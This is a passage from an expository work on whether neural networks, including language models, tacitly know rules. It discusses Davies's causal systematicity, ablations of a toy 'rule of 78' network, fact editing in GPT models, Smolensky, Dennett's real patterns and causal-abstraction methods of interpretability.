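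This requires more than conforming to a rule. A program that stores "walk" with "walked", "talk" with "talked" and so on conforms to the rule of adding *-ed* for every verb in its memory. But each verb has its own entry, and deleting one leaves the others intact. The requirement is also weaker than having an explicit rule, because the common factor need not contain a statement of the rule. Budding points out that Davies does not require anyone to be able to say what the factor represents. This leaves open whether such a state should be called "knowledge".

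Brain injuries rarely affect just one mechanism, but with a network, an experimenter can set chosen weights to zero and see which outputs change.

### Removing the swap and removing the exception

In the hand-built network for the rule of 78, we can work out the results on paper. Its weights of +3 and −3 from inputs 7 and 8 carry out the swap, and its weights of +2 and −2 from inputs 1 and 4 produce the exception, 1-4-7. The table shows how often output 7 is correct at temperature 1, first in the intact network, then with all the weights of +3 and −3 set to zero, and finally with all the weights of +2 and −2 set to zero instead.

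| Input pattern | Intact network | Without the weights of ±3 | Without the weights of ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-4-7 (the exception) | 73% | 98% | 5% |
| 7 with either 1 or 4 | 73% | 12% | 95% |
| 7 with neither | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| 8 with neither | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| 8 with either 1 or 4 | 99% | 88% | 95% |
| 1-4-8 | 99.9% | 98% | 95% |

Without the weights of ±3, the network no longer swaps 7 and 8, because output 7 responds the same way to either input. It still gets 1-5-8 right 88 percent of the time, but only because the +2 from input 1 tends to turn output 7 on regardless. For the same reason, it gets 1-5-7 wrong 88 percent of the time. The exception survives and becomes more reliable, because input 7 no longer inhibits output 7.

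Without the weights of ±2, the network changes its usual output only for the exception, turning 1-4-7 into 1-4-8. The other 17 patterns keep their usual outputs, although their error rates change. The swap and the exception therefore each have causes that the network can lose while keeping the other.

It is less clear that the swap has a single cause. If we set only the weights from input 7 to zero, the network makes errors on patterns that contain 7, but nothing changes for those that contain 8. By Davies's definition, the network seems to know two narrow rules, "7 becomes 8" and "8 becomes 7", instead of one rule that covers both. If any collection of parts could count as one factor, we could count the four weights of ±3 as one, but we could also count all the entries in a list as one, and the definition would exclude nothing. Davies refers to a component mechanism, which suggests something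 more unified, but this leaves open how unified the component has to be.

The network that Rumelhart and McClelland trained is a harder case because learning the exception changed every weight into output 7. But setting the weights from inputs 1 and 4 to zero removes only the exception. Output 7's net input for 1-4-7 falls from 49 to −92, so the network treats the pattern as regular, while the net input for the other 17 patterns keeps the right sign. A stored item can thus depend on particular weights even if learning it changed many others.

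Removing the swap from the trained network, by setting the weights from inputs 7 and 8 to zero, gives a less straightforward result. Output 7's net input for 2-5-8 is then −56, and at the training temperature of 15 the unit stays off about 98 percent of the time. The adjusted version of these weights behaves identically before the intervention, but its weights from inputs 2 and 5 are about zero. After the same intervention, output 7's net input for 2-5-8 is about zero, so the unit comes on half the time. In both versions the response stops depending on whether 7 or 8 is on, which is good evidence that the weights we removed carry out the swap. We can't infer much from the particular errors, because they depend on which of the two equivalent sets of weights we damaged.

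### Davies's argument about distributed networks

In the rule-of-78 network, one input unit stands for 7 in every pattern that contains it. Davies argued in *Connectionism, Modularity, and Tacit Knowledge* (1989) that matters are different in networks with distributed representations, where each item is a pattern over many units. His argument has roughly this form:

1. A system tacitly knows a rule only if it is strictly causally systematic, with the same factor at work in every case that the rule covers.
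2. Strict causal systematicity requires the inputs covered by the rule to share a syntactic property.
3. In a distributed network, the patterns for these inputs have only a family resemblance. Each overlaps with some of the others, but no one feature need occur in all of them.
4. So it is at best approximately correct to say that such a network tacitly knows a rule.

A "syntactic" property here is a physical feature of an input, unrelated to grammar, that determines how the system processes it, much as the shape of a key determines which locks it opens. Budding illustrates the lack of a shared property with the word "coffee", which may produce somewhat different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". A conventional program would use the same symbol both times.

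The third premise is plausible for the 1986 past-tense network, whose input units stand for combinations of sounds, with none for "regular verb" or "verb stem". "Walk" and "rick" share some units because they end in the same consonant, but regular verbs as a group have no sound in common that irregular verbs lack. Other networks have grammatical information in their input. The transformers in the Spanish experiments, for example, received labels for person and mood, so every input that called for a subjunctive contained the same symbol, whatever the verb.

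The second premise is more doubtful. Suppose a group contains three input patterns over three units: one has units 1 and 2 on, another has 1 and 3, and the third has 2 and 3. No unit is on in all three. A hidden unit that receives +1 from each input unit that is on, and comes on only if the total exceeds 1.5, will come on for all three patterns but stay off if only one input unit is on. If the rest of the network depends on this hidden unit, the hidden unit is a common cause of all three outputs, and removing it changes them all. Inputs with only a family resemblance can therefore produce their outputs through a strict common cause further inside the network.

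Davies could reply that the three patterns do share a property, since each has at least two units on. But if a property like that counts as syntactic, patterns in distributed networks can have one too, and the third premise loses its force. The argument needs a notion of a syntactic property that excludes this one without simply requiring a particular unit to be on every time.

The 1986 network has no hidden units, so it could not group different patterns in this way. But each of its output units has a threshold, which is the same for every verb. If a unit for part of the regular ending had a low enough threshold, it would tend to come on for any stem, and the inputs for irregular verbs would have to keep it off. The threshold would then be a common cause of many regular forms, even if the verbs shared no sounds.

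The first premise requires tacit knowledge to be strict, but it may not have to be. If it must be strict, English speakers may not have it either. McClelland and Patterson cited evidence that a verb's sound and meaning influence its regular past tense. If they are right, the causes of "plipped" and "ploamphed" overlap but are not exactly the same, and anyone who insists on strictness would have to say that English speakers know the rule only approximately.

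It seems better to accept that causal systematicity comes in degrees and to measure it. An experimenter could remove a supposed common factor, then count how many regular verbs lose their ending and how many irregular verbs and unrelated words also change. This approach allows for more tacit knowledge than Paul Smolensky's view, a standard one in connectionism, which Andy Clark discusses in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990). On that view, the rules describe an idealised part of a network's behaviour, but the network doesn't behave as it does because it knows them, even tacitly.

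### Schröder's objection

Measuring degrees would also help with an objection the philosopher Jürgen Schröder raised in 1998. A distributed network and a look-up table, which has a separate entry for each verb, both fail Davies's strict test. The definition therefore puts them in the same class, which Schröder thought was counterintuitive.

Adding an entry for "give" to a lookup table has no effect on "live", but the two verbs share weights in the 1986 network, so training on one can change the output for the other. Evans looked for this kind of dependence when he asked how a speaker acquires and loses the ability to understand a sentence.

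Schröder proposed a modified account of causal systematicity and linked it to the idea that several dispositions can have the same basis. The free electrons in a piece of copper, for example, explain why it conducts both electricity and heat. Similarly, some of the same weights in the 1986 network contribute to "walked", "talked" and other regular forms. A table with separate entries has no such shared basis.

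But some of these weights also contribute to "clung" and "membled". If a shared basis were enough, the network would have one large piece of knowledge about all verbs, and we could not say it knew the regular past tense in particular. Any version of the criterion that separates networks from tables must also take into account how closely the shared causes match the cases the rule covers. The hand-built rule-of-78 network does quite well by this standard, because removing the exception's weights changes the usual output for only one pattern out of 18.

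Schröder also thought an implicit rule might be psychologically real without having effects of its own. If so, failing to find a separate cause for *-ed* would not prove that a speaker or a network lacks the rule. But this view makes Quine's challenge harder to answer, because Evans and Davies had relied on causes to distinguish one set of rules from an equivalent set. Without causes, something else would have to distinguish them.

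### Facts in language models

Budding argues that large language models can meet a relaxed version of Davies's conditions. She concentrates on facts instead of grammar. A model may complete both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris". If it memorised the sentences separately, each should have its own causal path to the answer. If it tacitly knows where the Eiffel Tower is, a single factor should contribute to both completions, and a different factor should contribute to completions of sentences about the Brandenburg Gate.

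Budding still requires a causal common factor but relaxes the requirement of shared syntactic properties. A language model converts each word of its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. In her view, inputs with similar meanings only need to be close together in the space of embeddings, without sharing an identical feature, because this closeness lets the network recognise them as similar and process them in the same way.

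The example with three input patterns partly supports her because it shows that inputs can lead to the same internal state without sharing a unit. But closeness does not guarantee a common cause. "Swim" and "trim" sound alike, but a network that inflects both correctly must treat them differently. Closeness in meaning does not pick out the regular verbs either. "Walk" is closer in meaning to "run" than to "melt", but it takes the same ending as "melt".

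Budding may also have conceded more to Davies than she needed to. The embedding layer of a standard transformer gives a word the same list of numbers each time, apart from any information about its position, and later layers adapt that list to the context. Two sentences that contain "Eiffel Tower" therefore start with the same numbers for those words, apart from position. The relaxed condition matters more for descriptions that use different words, such as "the most famous iron tower in France".

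As evidence of common factors, Budding cites *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues changed facts inside language models. They first used causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact. They disrupted the model's activations so that it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations a few at a time to find which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to the multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers. These are the parts of a transformer that process each position separately between rounds of attention.

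Meng and colleagues then changed weights in one of these layers. They treated the weights as a memory that turns a key, the pattern of activation for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, into a value, a pattern that carries information about the subject. If W is the table of weights, k the key and v the value, then Wk = v. Suppose that the key k\* should now produce a new value v\*, such as one that leads to "Rome". In a simplified form, the new weights are

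W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) k\*ᵀ / (k\* · k\*)

where k\*ᵀ is the key written as a row, and the dot means multiplying two patterns number by number and adding up the results. For any other key k, the edited weights give

W′k = Wk + (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\* · k) / (k\* · k\*)

The last fraction measures how much k overlaps with the edited key. It is 1 for the edited key itself and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with it. A paraphrase of the original sentence whose key has an overlap of 0.9 receives 90 percent of the change. (The full method also accounts for which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs them less.) "Give" and "live" influence each other in the 1986 network for much the same reason, because their input patterns overlap.

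The experiments measured whether each edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it left unrelated facts unchanged. Budding reports that the edits did well on both measures, though not perfectly. This is roughly what we should expect if the edits intervened on a causal common factor. She considers the result compelling but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge.

She also gives several reasons for caution. The edits may sometimes have missed the common factor. The same units can take part in many processes, so changing them may damage other knowledge. A fact may also be spread over several layers, while Meng and colleagues looked for it one layer at a time. GPT-J, the model she discusses, is an early one, although she thinks it reasonable to assume that newer models can also acquire tacit knowledge.

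### What a successful edit shows

Her most serious caution concerns where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments and found that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits in the places causal tracing had picked out. Causal tracing may still identify activations that matter for an answer, but a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored where the experimenter edited the network.

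The hand-built rule-of-78 network shows how this can happen. It turns 2-5-7 into 2-5-8, and inputs 2 and 5 have no influence on outputs 7 and 8, since the weights between them are zero. To make 2-5-7 a new exception, we can raise the weights from inputs 2 and 5 to output 7 to +2, and lower the corresponding weights to output 8 to −2. Output 7 then receives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the network usually leaves the pattern unchanged. The edit works even though the weights it changes contributed nothing to the old response. We can test whether a response depends on particular weights by removing them, but adding to them tests only whether it could.

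This edit also has side effects. The pattern 1-5-7 now receives +2 from input 1 and +2 from input 5, so the network usually leaves it unchanged too. The same happens to 2-4-7. Both patterns should be regular, and no other choice of weights would solve the problem. If w₁ is the weight from input 1 to output 7, and so on, then to keep both exceptions and both regular patterns the network needs

w₁ + w₄ + w₇ > 0 and w₂ + w₅ + w₇ > 0

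w₁ + w₅ + w₇ < 0 and w₂ + w₄ + w₇ < 0

The two sums in the first line add up to w₁ + w₂ + w₄ + w₅ + 2w₇, and so do the two in the second line, so this total would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. In a network this small, a new exception must therefore sometimes spread to its neighbours.

Language models have many layers and can keep far more facts apart, but edits to them often spread too little. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen, Mor Geva and colleagues tested whether editing a fact also changes the facts that should follow from it. If a model learns that someone is Johnny Depp's son, for example, it should also treat him as a brother of Depp's daughter. The editing methods often failed to produce such changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zexuan Zhong and colleagues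 found that edited models could usually repeat a new fact but did badly on questions that required combining it with another one, such as who is married to the prime minister after an edit has changed who the prime minister is.

These failures weaken Budding's evidence but do not refute her claim. If the edits had changed a single factor behind everything the model does with a fact, the model's handling of the fact's consequences should have changed too. Perhaps the factor covers only direct statements of the fact, and the model stores many of the consequences separately. Or perhaps there is a broader factor, and the edits masked part of its effect without changing it. Success with paraphrases is compatible with both explanations, because we would expect from the edit's formula a change wherever the keys overlap.

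Even a perfect edit of this sort would tell us little about the regular past tense. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome is like changing the past tense of one verb, so that a model writes "goed" instead of "went" in every sentence. That would reveal a common factor behind the many uses of "go", like the state for a single name in Evans's language, which ten sentences depend on. The rule of adding *-ed* applies to thousands of verbs, and it is more like the general axiom for combining names with predicates, which all 100 sentences depend on.

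## Rule talk as an approximate description

Davies allowed that it could be approximately correct to say that a distributed network knows a rule. Many connectionists would accept this. McClelland and Patterson, for example, regard "rule-governed" as an approximate description of how people use the past tense, but deny that any rules operate when people produce it. "The network knows the rule" would then be like "the Earth is a sphere", which is good enough for most purposes but wrong in detail. Whether this defence of rule talk succeeds depends on what makes such a description approximate, and on whether an approximate description can also be true.

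### Smolensky's two levels

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave the fullest version of this idea in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), which distinguishes two levels at which we can describe a network. The conceptual level uses the concepts that people consciously apply to a task, such as "go", "went" and "past tense". The subconceptual level uses the activations of single units and the weights between them. In the 1986 past-tense model, no single unit stands for the word "go". The model represents it as a large pattern over units that stand for small features of sound.

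Smolensky's central hypothesis concerns skills that people exercise without consciously following instructions, such as fluent speech. He proposed that a complete, formal and precise account of these skills is generally possible only at the subconceptual level. A conceptual description will generally be incomplete (covering only some aspects of the process), informal, or imprecise (holding only approximately or under idealised conditions). The rule "to form the past tense, add *-ed*" is formal enough, but as a description of the 1986 network it is incomplete and imprecise.

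Smolensky compared the two levels of description, rules and networks, to classical and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws predict the path of a thrown ball very well, although the ball consists of particles that do not obey them. Quantum mechanics explains why Newton's laws work for balls and fail for electrons. In the same way, Smolensky wanted a theory of networks that would explain where rules describe them well, and why. He argued that the science of language should consist, as far as possible, of laws stated in words rather than tables of weights, even if connection strengths best capture what a speaker knows.

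His main example was a network he and Mary Riley had built to answer questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. One set of units represents whether each current, voltage and resistance goes up, goes down or stays the same. Another set represents the combinations of changes that physics allows. By Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance, so one allowed combination is a higher resistance, an unchanged current and a higher voltage. No unit contains the law itself. The units change one another's values hundreds of times until the network settles into a state that fits both the question and the allowed combinations as well as possible.

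Smolensky could prove that the network always finds the right answer if a question has exactly one and the network has unlimited time. Under those conditions it behaves as if it had Ohm's law written inside it. Parts of the answer settle in essentially the order in which a rule-based program would derive them. But with too little time, the network may get the answer wrong. With contradictory information, it satisfies as many of the circuit's laws as it can and may violate Ohm's law, whereas a program that reasoned strictly from the laws could derive anything from a contradiction.

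The proof makes this more than an analogy because it shows in advance when the rule description will hold. But Smolensky and Riley built the knowledge of circuits into their network's connections, whereas Rumelhart and McClelland's network learned from examples. Rumelhart and McClelland had no such proof, and found where the rule failed by testing the network on verbs it had not been trained on.

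The rule description also leaves out how the network will respond to further learning. As Smolensky pointed out, learning many regular verbs can undo the past-tense network's knowledge that the past tense of *go* is *went*. You couldn't predict this from the statement "The past tense of *go* is *went*", which seems to describe something a child either knows or doesn't, whatever other verbs the child knows.

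### Implementing, replacing or revising the rules

A computer can also be described at different levels, but Pinker and Prince pointed out that nobody calls the program an "approximate" description of what the computer does and the description of its chips the exact one. Both are exact. If a rule described a network the way a program describes a computer, calling the rule approximate would be a mistake.

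Pinker and Prince argue that whether a network implements rules or replaces them depends on how closely its parts match the rules. In implementational connectionism, small networks carry out elementary steps, such as matching an input against memory, and feed into one another according to the structure of the rules. In eliminative connectionism, no part of the network corresponds to a step in the rules, no stage of learning corresponds to adding a component, and no kind of damage removes just one component. The rules are at most a convenient summary of the network's outputs.

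What they called revisionist-symbol-processing connectionism lies between these. In this case, researchers find separate internal items that have a meaning and that a theory can treat as symbols. But these may differ greatly from the symbols that linguists arrived at by studying language alone, and may lead to different predictions about learning and breakdown.

Smolensky rejected the view that networks merely implement rules, because it implies that the conceptual level has an exact account of its own. He also called it naive to expect theories of networks to replace all others. He thought good lower-level theories usually enrich higher-level ones and explain their successes and failures. His view of the mechanism was close to the eliminative option, but he thought rules explain more than a handy summary would.

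A program describes a real computer exactly only while the hardware works, as Kripke observed about machines in general. If the computer departs from its program, something in it has failed. But no part of the 1986 network had failed when it produced "squakt" for "squat", using the same weights and additions that produce "walked". The rule therefore only approximates what that network does, even when the network is working properly.

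Researchers have disputed whether three children's recorded speech shows one of the signs that Pinker and Prince mentioned, a component being put in place. Gary Marcus and colleagues took each child's first error of the "comed" kind to mark the arrival of the rule. One child, Adam, made his first such error in a three-month period when his use of the regular ending, where it was required, rose from 0 to 100 percent, as if a component had been installed. According to McClelland and Patterson, James Hoeffner noticed that the 100 percent was based on only eight observations, and that the same error also fell within a six-month period when the rate rose from 24 to 44 percent. The combined data from the three children suggest a gradual rise over about a year. This counts against a sudden installation, but not against a rule that children come to apply more and more reliably.

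### Can an approximate rule be true?

In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary printed with Smolensky's article, Stich argued that the comparison with physics has more drastic consequences than Smolensky recognised. If quantum mechanics is right, classical mechanics is false, however useful it may be. Likewise, if the exact laws of thought hold only at the level of units, theories that explain thought by rules and symbols are false.

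Stich also suspected that the symbols in these theories do not exist, much as he, Ramsey and Garon later argued about beliefs. He compared the symbols to caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century scientists believed carried heat. For many years the theory of caloric gave increasingly accurate predictions. Then physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules, and because nothing in the new theory resembled a fluid, they concluded that caloric did not exist. Stich thought that scientists would reach the same conclusion about mental symbols, because a network has no separate items that it could add, remove or move around like symbols. He admitted that this was a judgement call.

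Stich is right about unqualified claims. "The 1986 network adds *-ed* to unseen regular verbs" is false, because its strongest response was wrong for 17 of the 72 it was tested on. But it is true that the network adds *-ed* correctly to about three quarters of them. Likewise, Newton's laws are false as universal laws, but they do predict the path of a ball to within a tiny margin. A coarse description can be true if it comes with a range and a margin of error, or if the people using it already understand both.

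The argument from caloric applies only to descriptions of what is inside a system. "The network adds *-ed* to most regular verbs" describes only the network's behavior. "The network puts the verb stem in place of a variable" describes an internal mechanism, one that the 1986 model does not have. "It knows the rule" can mean either. The phrase is convenient when a listener takes it as a forecast of what the network will do with ordinary verbs, but misleading when the listener infers that the network must be able to handle any stem.

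An approximation of this kind can be more or less close. Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, observed that everyday and scientific descriptions differ in vagueness, so we should expect only an approximate mapping between them. This leaves open how to measure the closeness of that mapping.

### Dennett's test for a real pattern

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a measure that applies to any kind of data. He began with six pictures made by one program. For each picture, the program drew ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black squares. It then added random noise, more to some pictures than to others. In one picture the squares are nearly perfect, while in another the noise hides them completely.

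One way to transmit a picture is to send the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is a single choice between two possibilities). A shorter way is to describe the squares and then list the dots that don't fit. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, even if nobody has thought of that description. The picture hidden by noise contains no such pattern, even though the same program made it, because listing the exceptions would take at least as many bits as listing every dot.

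We can apply this to the 4,039 English verbs that Kirov and Cotterell used, of which 168 are irregular. Recording whether each verb is regular takes one bit per verb, or 4,039 bits. Alternatively, we can write "all regular, except the following" and list the exceptions. Twelve bits allow 4,096 combinations, enough to identify any of the verbs, so the exceptions take 168 × 12 = 2,016 bits. Even with the few extra bits for the rule, this is about half the length of the full record. This simple code would stop saving space at about 330 exceptions, though a more efficient code could handle more. The regular past tense is therefore a real pattern in English by a wide margin.

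Dennett distinguished three ways of dealing with noise, and all three suit the 1986 network. We can list every exception ("adds *-ed*, but turns *tour* into *toureder*", and so on), state only how common exceptions are ("adds *-ed* correctly to three out of four unseen regular verbs"), or ignore them ("adds *-ed*"). The choice depends on what the description is for. An exact description of the network needs 211,600 weights and 460 thresholds, while the rule takes one line but wrongly predicts some of the network's outputs.

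Two people may also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagined Jones, who uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, and Brown, who uses a more complicated one and expects few. Both can make money betting on the next item if they allow for their errors when choosing odds. With the past-tense network, Jones might predict that it will always add *-ed*, while Brown also learns that verbs that sound like "sleep" may get forms like "slept". Brown makes fewer mistakes but has to do more work for each prediction. Dennett saw no need to decide that only one of the patterns is real.

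A coarse description can be useful even when people know the exact law. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, one law determines every cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid, and other shapes, called eaters, can destroy them. An observer can use gliders and eaters to predict what will happen without calculating every cell. These predictions can fail if stray cells get in the way, whereas the law for single cells has no exceptions.

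### What prediction leaves out

One objection is that we can't learn what causes the outputs from how well a rule predicts them. A network, a long enough table of verbs and a program containing the rule could all give the same outputs, and therefore the same pattern.

Dennett attributed to Jerry Fodor the stricter view that the patterns people describe when they talk about beliefs are real only if an orderly process in the brain produces them and noise then obscures the result. Dennett's program made his own pictures this way, drawing perfect squares and then adding noise. Applied to grammar, this view would require an exact rule inside the speaker, with slips of the tongue and lapses of memory then distorting its output.

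Dennett replied that order can also arise from the combined effect of very many small events, none of which contains that order. He compared such patterns to the principles of aerodynamics, which describe good wings although no bird's wing contains a statement of them. This is essentially Rumelhart and McClelland's argument from the honeycomb, and it shows that a pattern in behaviour can be real without a matching process inside. But accepting it also means conceding the objection, because we then cannot tell from the pattern which kind of process produced it.

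But Dennett's criterion doesn't restrict the data to a system's ordinary outputs. They can also include what a network does after an experimenter changes something inside it. A rule that also predicts those outputs captures a causal pattern inside the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a method based on this idea in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

### Causal abstraction

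The method starts from an algorithm, a procedure with explicit steps, that might describe the network. The algorithm computes one or more intermediate variables on the way to its output. The experimenter aligns each variable with a part of the network, such as a group of units, and then tests the alignment as follows:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the network on the source and record the state of the aligned part.
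3. Run the network on the base, but put that part into the recorded state.
4. Do the same in the algorithm, by giving the variable the value it has for the source while processing the base.
5. Check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The experimenter repeats this for many pairs. The score, which researchers call interchange intervention accuracy, is

accuracy = pairs with the same output / all pairs tested

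If the interchange intervention accuracy is 1, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network for those inputs. A lower accuracy measures how well the algorithm approximates the network. Deleting a part, as in the tests of Davies's common factors, shows whether a response depends on that part. Transplanting the part's state from another input also shows whether the part carries the information that the algorithm assigns to it.

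The hand-built network for the rule of 78 is small enough to test completely. It swaps 7 and 8 in every pattern except 1-4-7. Output 7 receives +2 each from inputs 1 and 4, −3 from input 7 and +3 from input 8. To keep the example simple, suppose that output 7 comes on whenever its net input is positive, and that output 8 does the opposite. We can then compare three algorithms:

- **Plain rule:** always swap 7 and 8.
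- **Rule with a list:** if the pattern is 1-4-7, answer 7. Otherwise swap.
- **Rule with a context:** if units 1 and 4 are both on, answer 7. Otherwise swap.

The rule with a list resembles the words-and-rules theory, in which a speaker first searches memory for an exception. The rule with a context does not check for the exception as a whole. It still gives the right answer for 1-4-8, because swapping would also turn the 8 into a 7. The two algorithms therefore agree on all 18 patterns, and no test of ordinary outputs could distinguish them.

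However, the rule with a list has a variable for whether the pattern is on the list, while the rule with a context has one for whether 1 and 4 are both on. In the network, the natural part to align with either variable is the combined contribution of inputs 1 and 4 to the net input, which is 0, 2 or 4. Take 2-5-7 as the base and 1-4-8 as the source. Normally output 7 receives 0 − 3 = −3 for the base, so it stays off and the network answers 8. When the contribution from the source replaces the base's own, output 7 receives 4 − 3 = 1, so the network answers 7. The rule with a context predicts this, because 1 and 4 are both on in the source. The rule with a list doesn't, because 1-4-8 is not on the list, so it still swaps and answers 8.

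For the plain rule, the variable is which of inputs 7 and 8 is on, and the part of the network aligned with it is the contribution of those two inputs. The 18 patterns give 18 × 18 = 324 pairs of base and source.

| Algorithm | Ordinary outputs matched | Outputs matched after transplants |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | 17 of 18 | 306 of 324 (94.4%) |
| Rule with a list | 18 of 18 | 315 of 324 (97.2%) |
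| Rule with a context | 18 of 18 | 324 of 324 (100%) |

The rule with a context is a small example of the revision Pinker and Prince described as the middle option. It is still an exact rule, but it divides the cases differently from the rule and list a person would naturally write.

The example also shows why a high score can mislead. Only 32 of the 324 transplants of the contribution from inputs 1 and 4 change the network's answer, so an algorithm that ignored this contribution and always predicted the network's usual answer would score 90 percent. The rule with a list scores 97.2 percent overall, but correctly predicts only 24 of the 32 changes, or 75 percent. Making the units random again, with a temperature of 1, also lowers the expected score of the rule with a context to about 90 percent. The algorithm is no worse than before, but the network does not always give the answer that its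 net input makes more likely.

The score also depends on the alignment. With the weights that Rumelhart and McClelland's training produced, the same transplants match the rule with a context in 316 of 324 cases. If we shift those weights into their equivalent form, in which inputs 2, 3, 5 and 6 contribute almost nothing, the score rises to 324, although the network's behaviour is unchanged. Aligning the variable with the combined contribution of inputs 1 to 6 gives a perfect score for both sets of weights. The trained network computed the context, but spread the computation over more inputs than the first alignment covered.

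Researchers can't expect to guess the right part of a large network, so Geiger and colleagues later had a program search for it. They also allowed a variable to correspond to weighted sums of many activations instead of particular units, which makes it possible to find a variable in a distributed representation. This also gives experimenters more freedom, and with enough freedom they can make almost any algorithm fit.

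### When any algorithm fits

Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can align any network with any algorithm if they place no restriction on how they translate activations into variables. In one experiment, the team tested language models with random weights on working out who receives something in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The untrained models could not do this, but a sufficiently flexible alignment matched them to the algorithm for the task with 100 percent accuracy.

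The rule of 78 gives a rough idea of how this happens. Suppose we want the rule with a list to score perfectly. We can define "on the list" as the state in which inputs 1 and 4 together contribute 4 while input 7 contributes −3. To transplant "yes" into any base, we set the contributions to those values. To transplant "no" into 1-4-7, we change the 4 to 0, and we leave every other pattern alone. The algorithm now matches the network in all 324 cases. But our definition checks for the whole pattern 1-4-7, which is the very step we were hoping to find in the network. (Sutter and colleagues require a stricter, one-to-one translation between activations and variables, but they show that this does not prevent the problem.)

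The usual reply is to allow only simple alignments, such as weighted sums. This excludes most spurious alignments, and researchers can check for the rest by trying the same procedure on an untrained network or by testing the alignment on inputs not used to find it. Sutter and colleagues answer that the restriction assumes networks store information in this simple form. If a network stores a variable in a more complicated way, the restricted method will miss it. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better score.

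Dennett's accounting suggests part of an answer. The length of a network's description should include both the alignment and the algorithm. An alignment that needs as many bits as a full list of the network's responses compresses nothing, however high its score. This would rule out the alignments that make an untrained language model seem competent, if those alignments are as long as they appear to be. It would help less with the rule of 78, where the contrived alignment is only slightly longer than the natural one and the difference depends on the code we choose.

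### When several algorithms fit

Restricting the alignment still does not guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn a few ones and zeros into a single one or zero. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits, meaning subsets of a network's units and connections, could reproduce the network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the test of causal alignment with the same network, and one algorithm could align with different parts of it.

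Two algorithms can compute the same Boolean function in different steps. Suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and then excludes the case in which both are. Another checks for "only the first" and "only the second" and accepts either. If both algorithms align with the same network, Quine's problem arises again at the level of the network's internal workings. Evans and Davies had appealed to internal causes to decide between sets of rules with the same outputs, but here a test of internal causes does not decide between the two algorithms.

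Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a network, and that anyone who wants more will need stricter criteria. That is reasonable for an engineer, but whether it is enough to settle what a network knows depends on how the explanations differ. If one algorithm aligns with two parts of a network, the network may simply do the same thing twice. If one algorithm is a more detailed version of another, both can be true, like the patterns that Jones and Brown found. The difficult case is two algorithms whose steps conflict, because claiming that the network follows one of them then goes beyond the evidence.

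Their networks also made such ties likely, because a function of two binary inputs has only four input combinations, and hence only 16 pairs of base and source on which rival algorithms could differ. A task with thousands of verbs has far more such pairs. But a larger network also has many more parts that an algorithm could align with, so it is unclear whether ties become rarer as networks grow.

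A wider range of tests can sometimes distinguish between two descriptions that fit the same results. The regular past tense can be described as having three separate endings, or as having a single ending with a general adjustment for voicing. Suppose part of a network seems to make the ending voiceless after "stop". If we copy that part's state into the network while it processes "play", both descriptions predict that "played" will end in a *t* sound. But suppose the network also forms the "plays" of "she plays". If the adjustment is general, copying the same state there should turn the final *z* sound into an *s*, whereas the description with three past-tense endings doesn't predict this change.

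## What has been found inside trained networks

The test with "stop" and "play" is a thought experiment, but researchers have run comparable tests on real networks. Some looked for the mechanism behind an inflection. Others chose arithmetic, where the rule is undisputed and has no exceptions.

Most of these networks are language models, which read and write text in tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word with its own entry in the model's vocabulary. "Walked" may be one token, while the past tense of a rare verb may be split into two, the stem and "ed". A model with an entry for "walked" can produce it without adding "ed" to "walk".

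### One vector for the past tense

One study of inflection builds on an idea from word2vec, a 2013 network that gives each word a fixed vector, or list of numbers. As *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector closest to the one for "queen". The same arithmetic captures some word formation. For example, "walker" minus "walk" plus "swim" leads to "swimmer".

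In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick looked for something similar in transformers. To predict the next token, a transformer keeps a running vector. Each round of attention adds its output to this vector, and so does each feed-forward network (another name for the multilayer perceptrons in which Meng and colleagues edited facts). After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

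Merullo and colleagues applied this last step after every layer, to see which token the model ranked highest at that point. They mainly used GPT2-Medium, a small model with 24 layers. When it answered a question about the capital of Poland, "Poland" ranked highest after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19. With verbs, the stem also tended to rise in the ranking first, and then the past tense overtook it.

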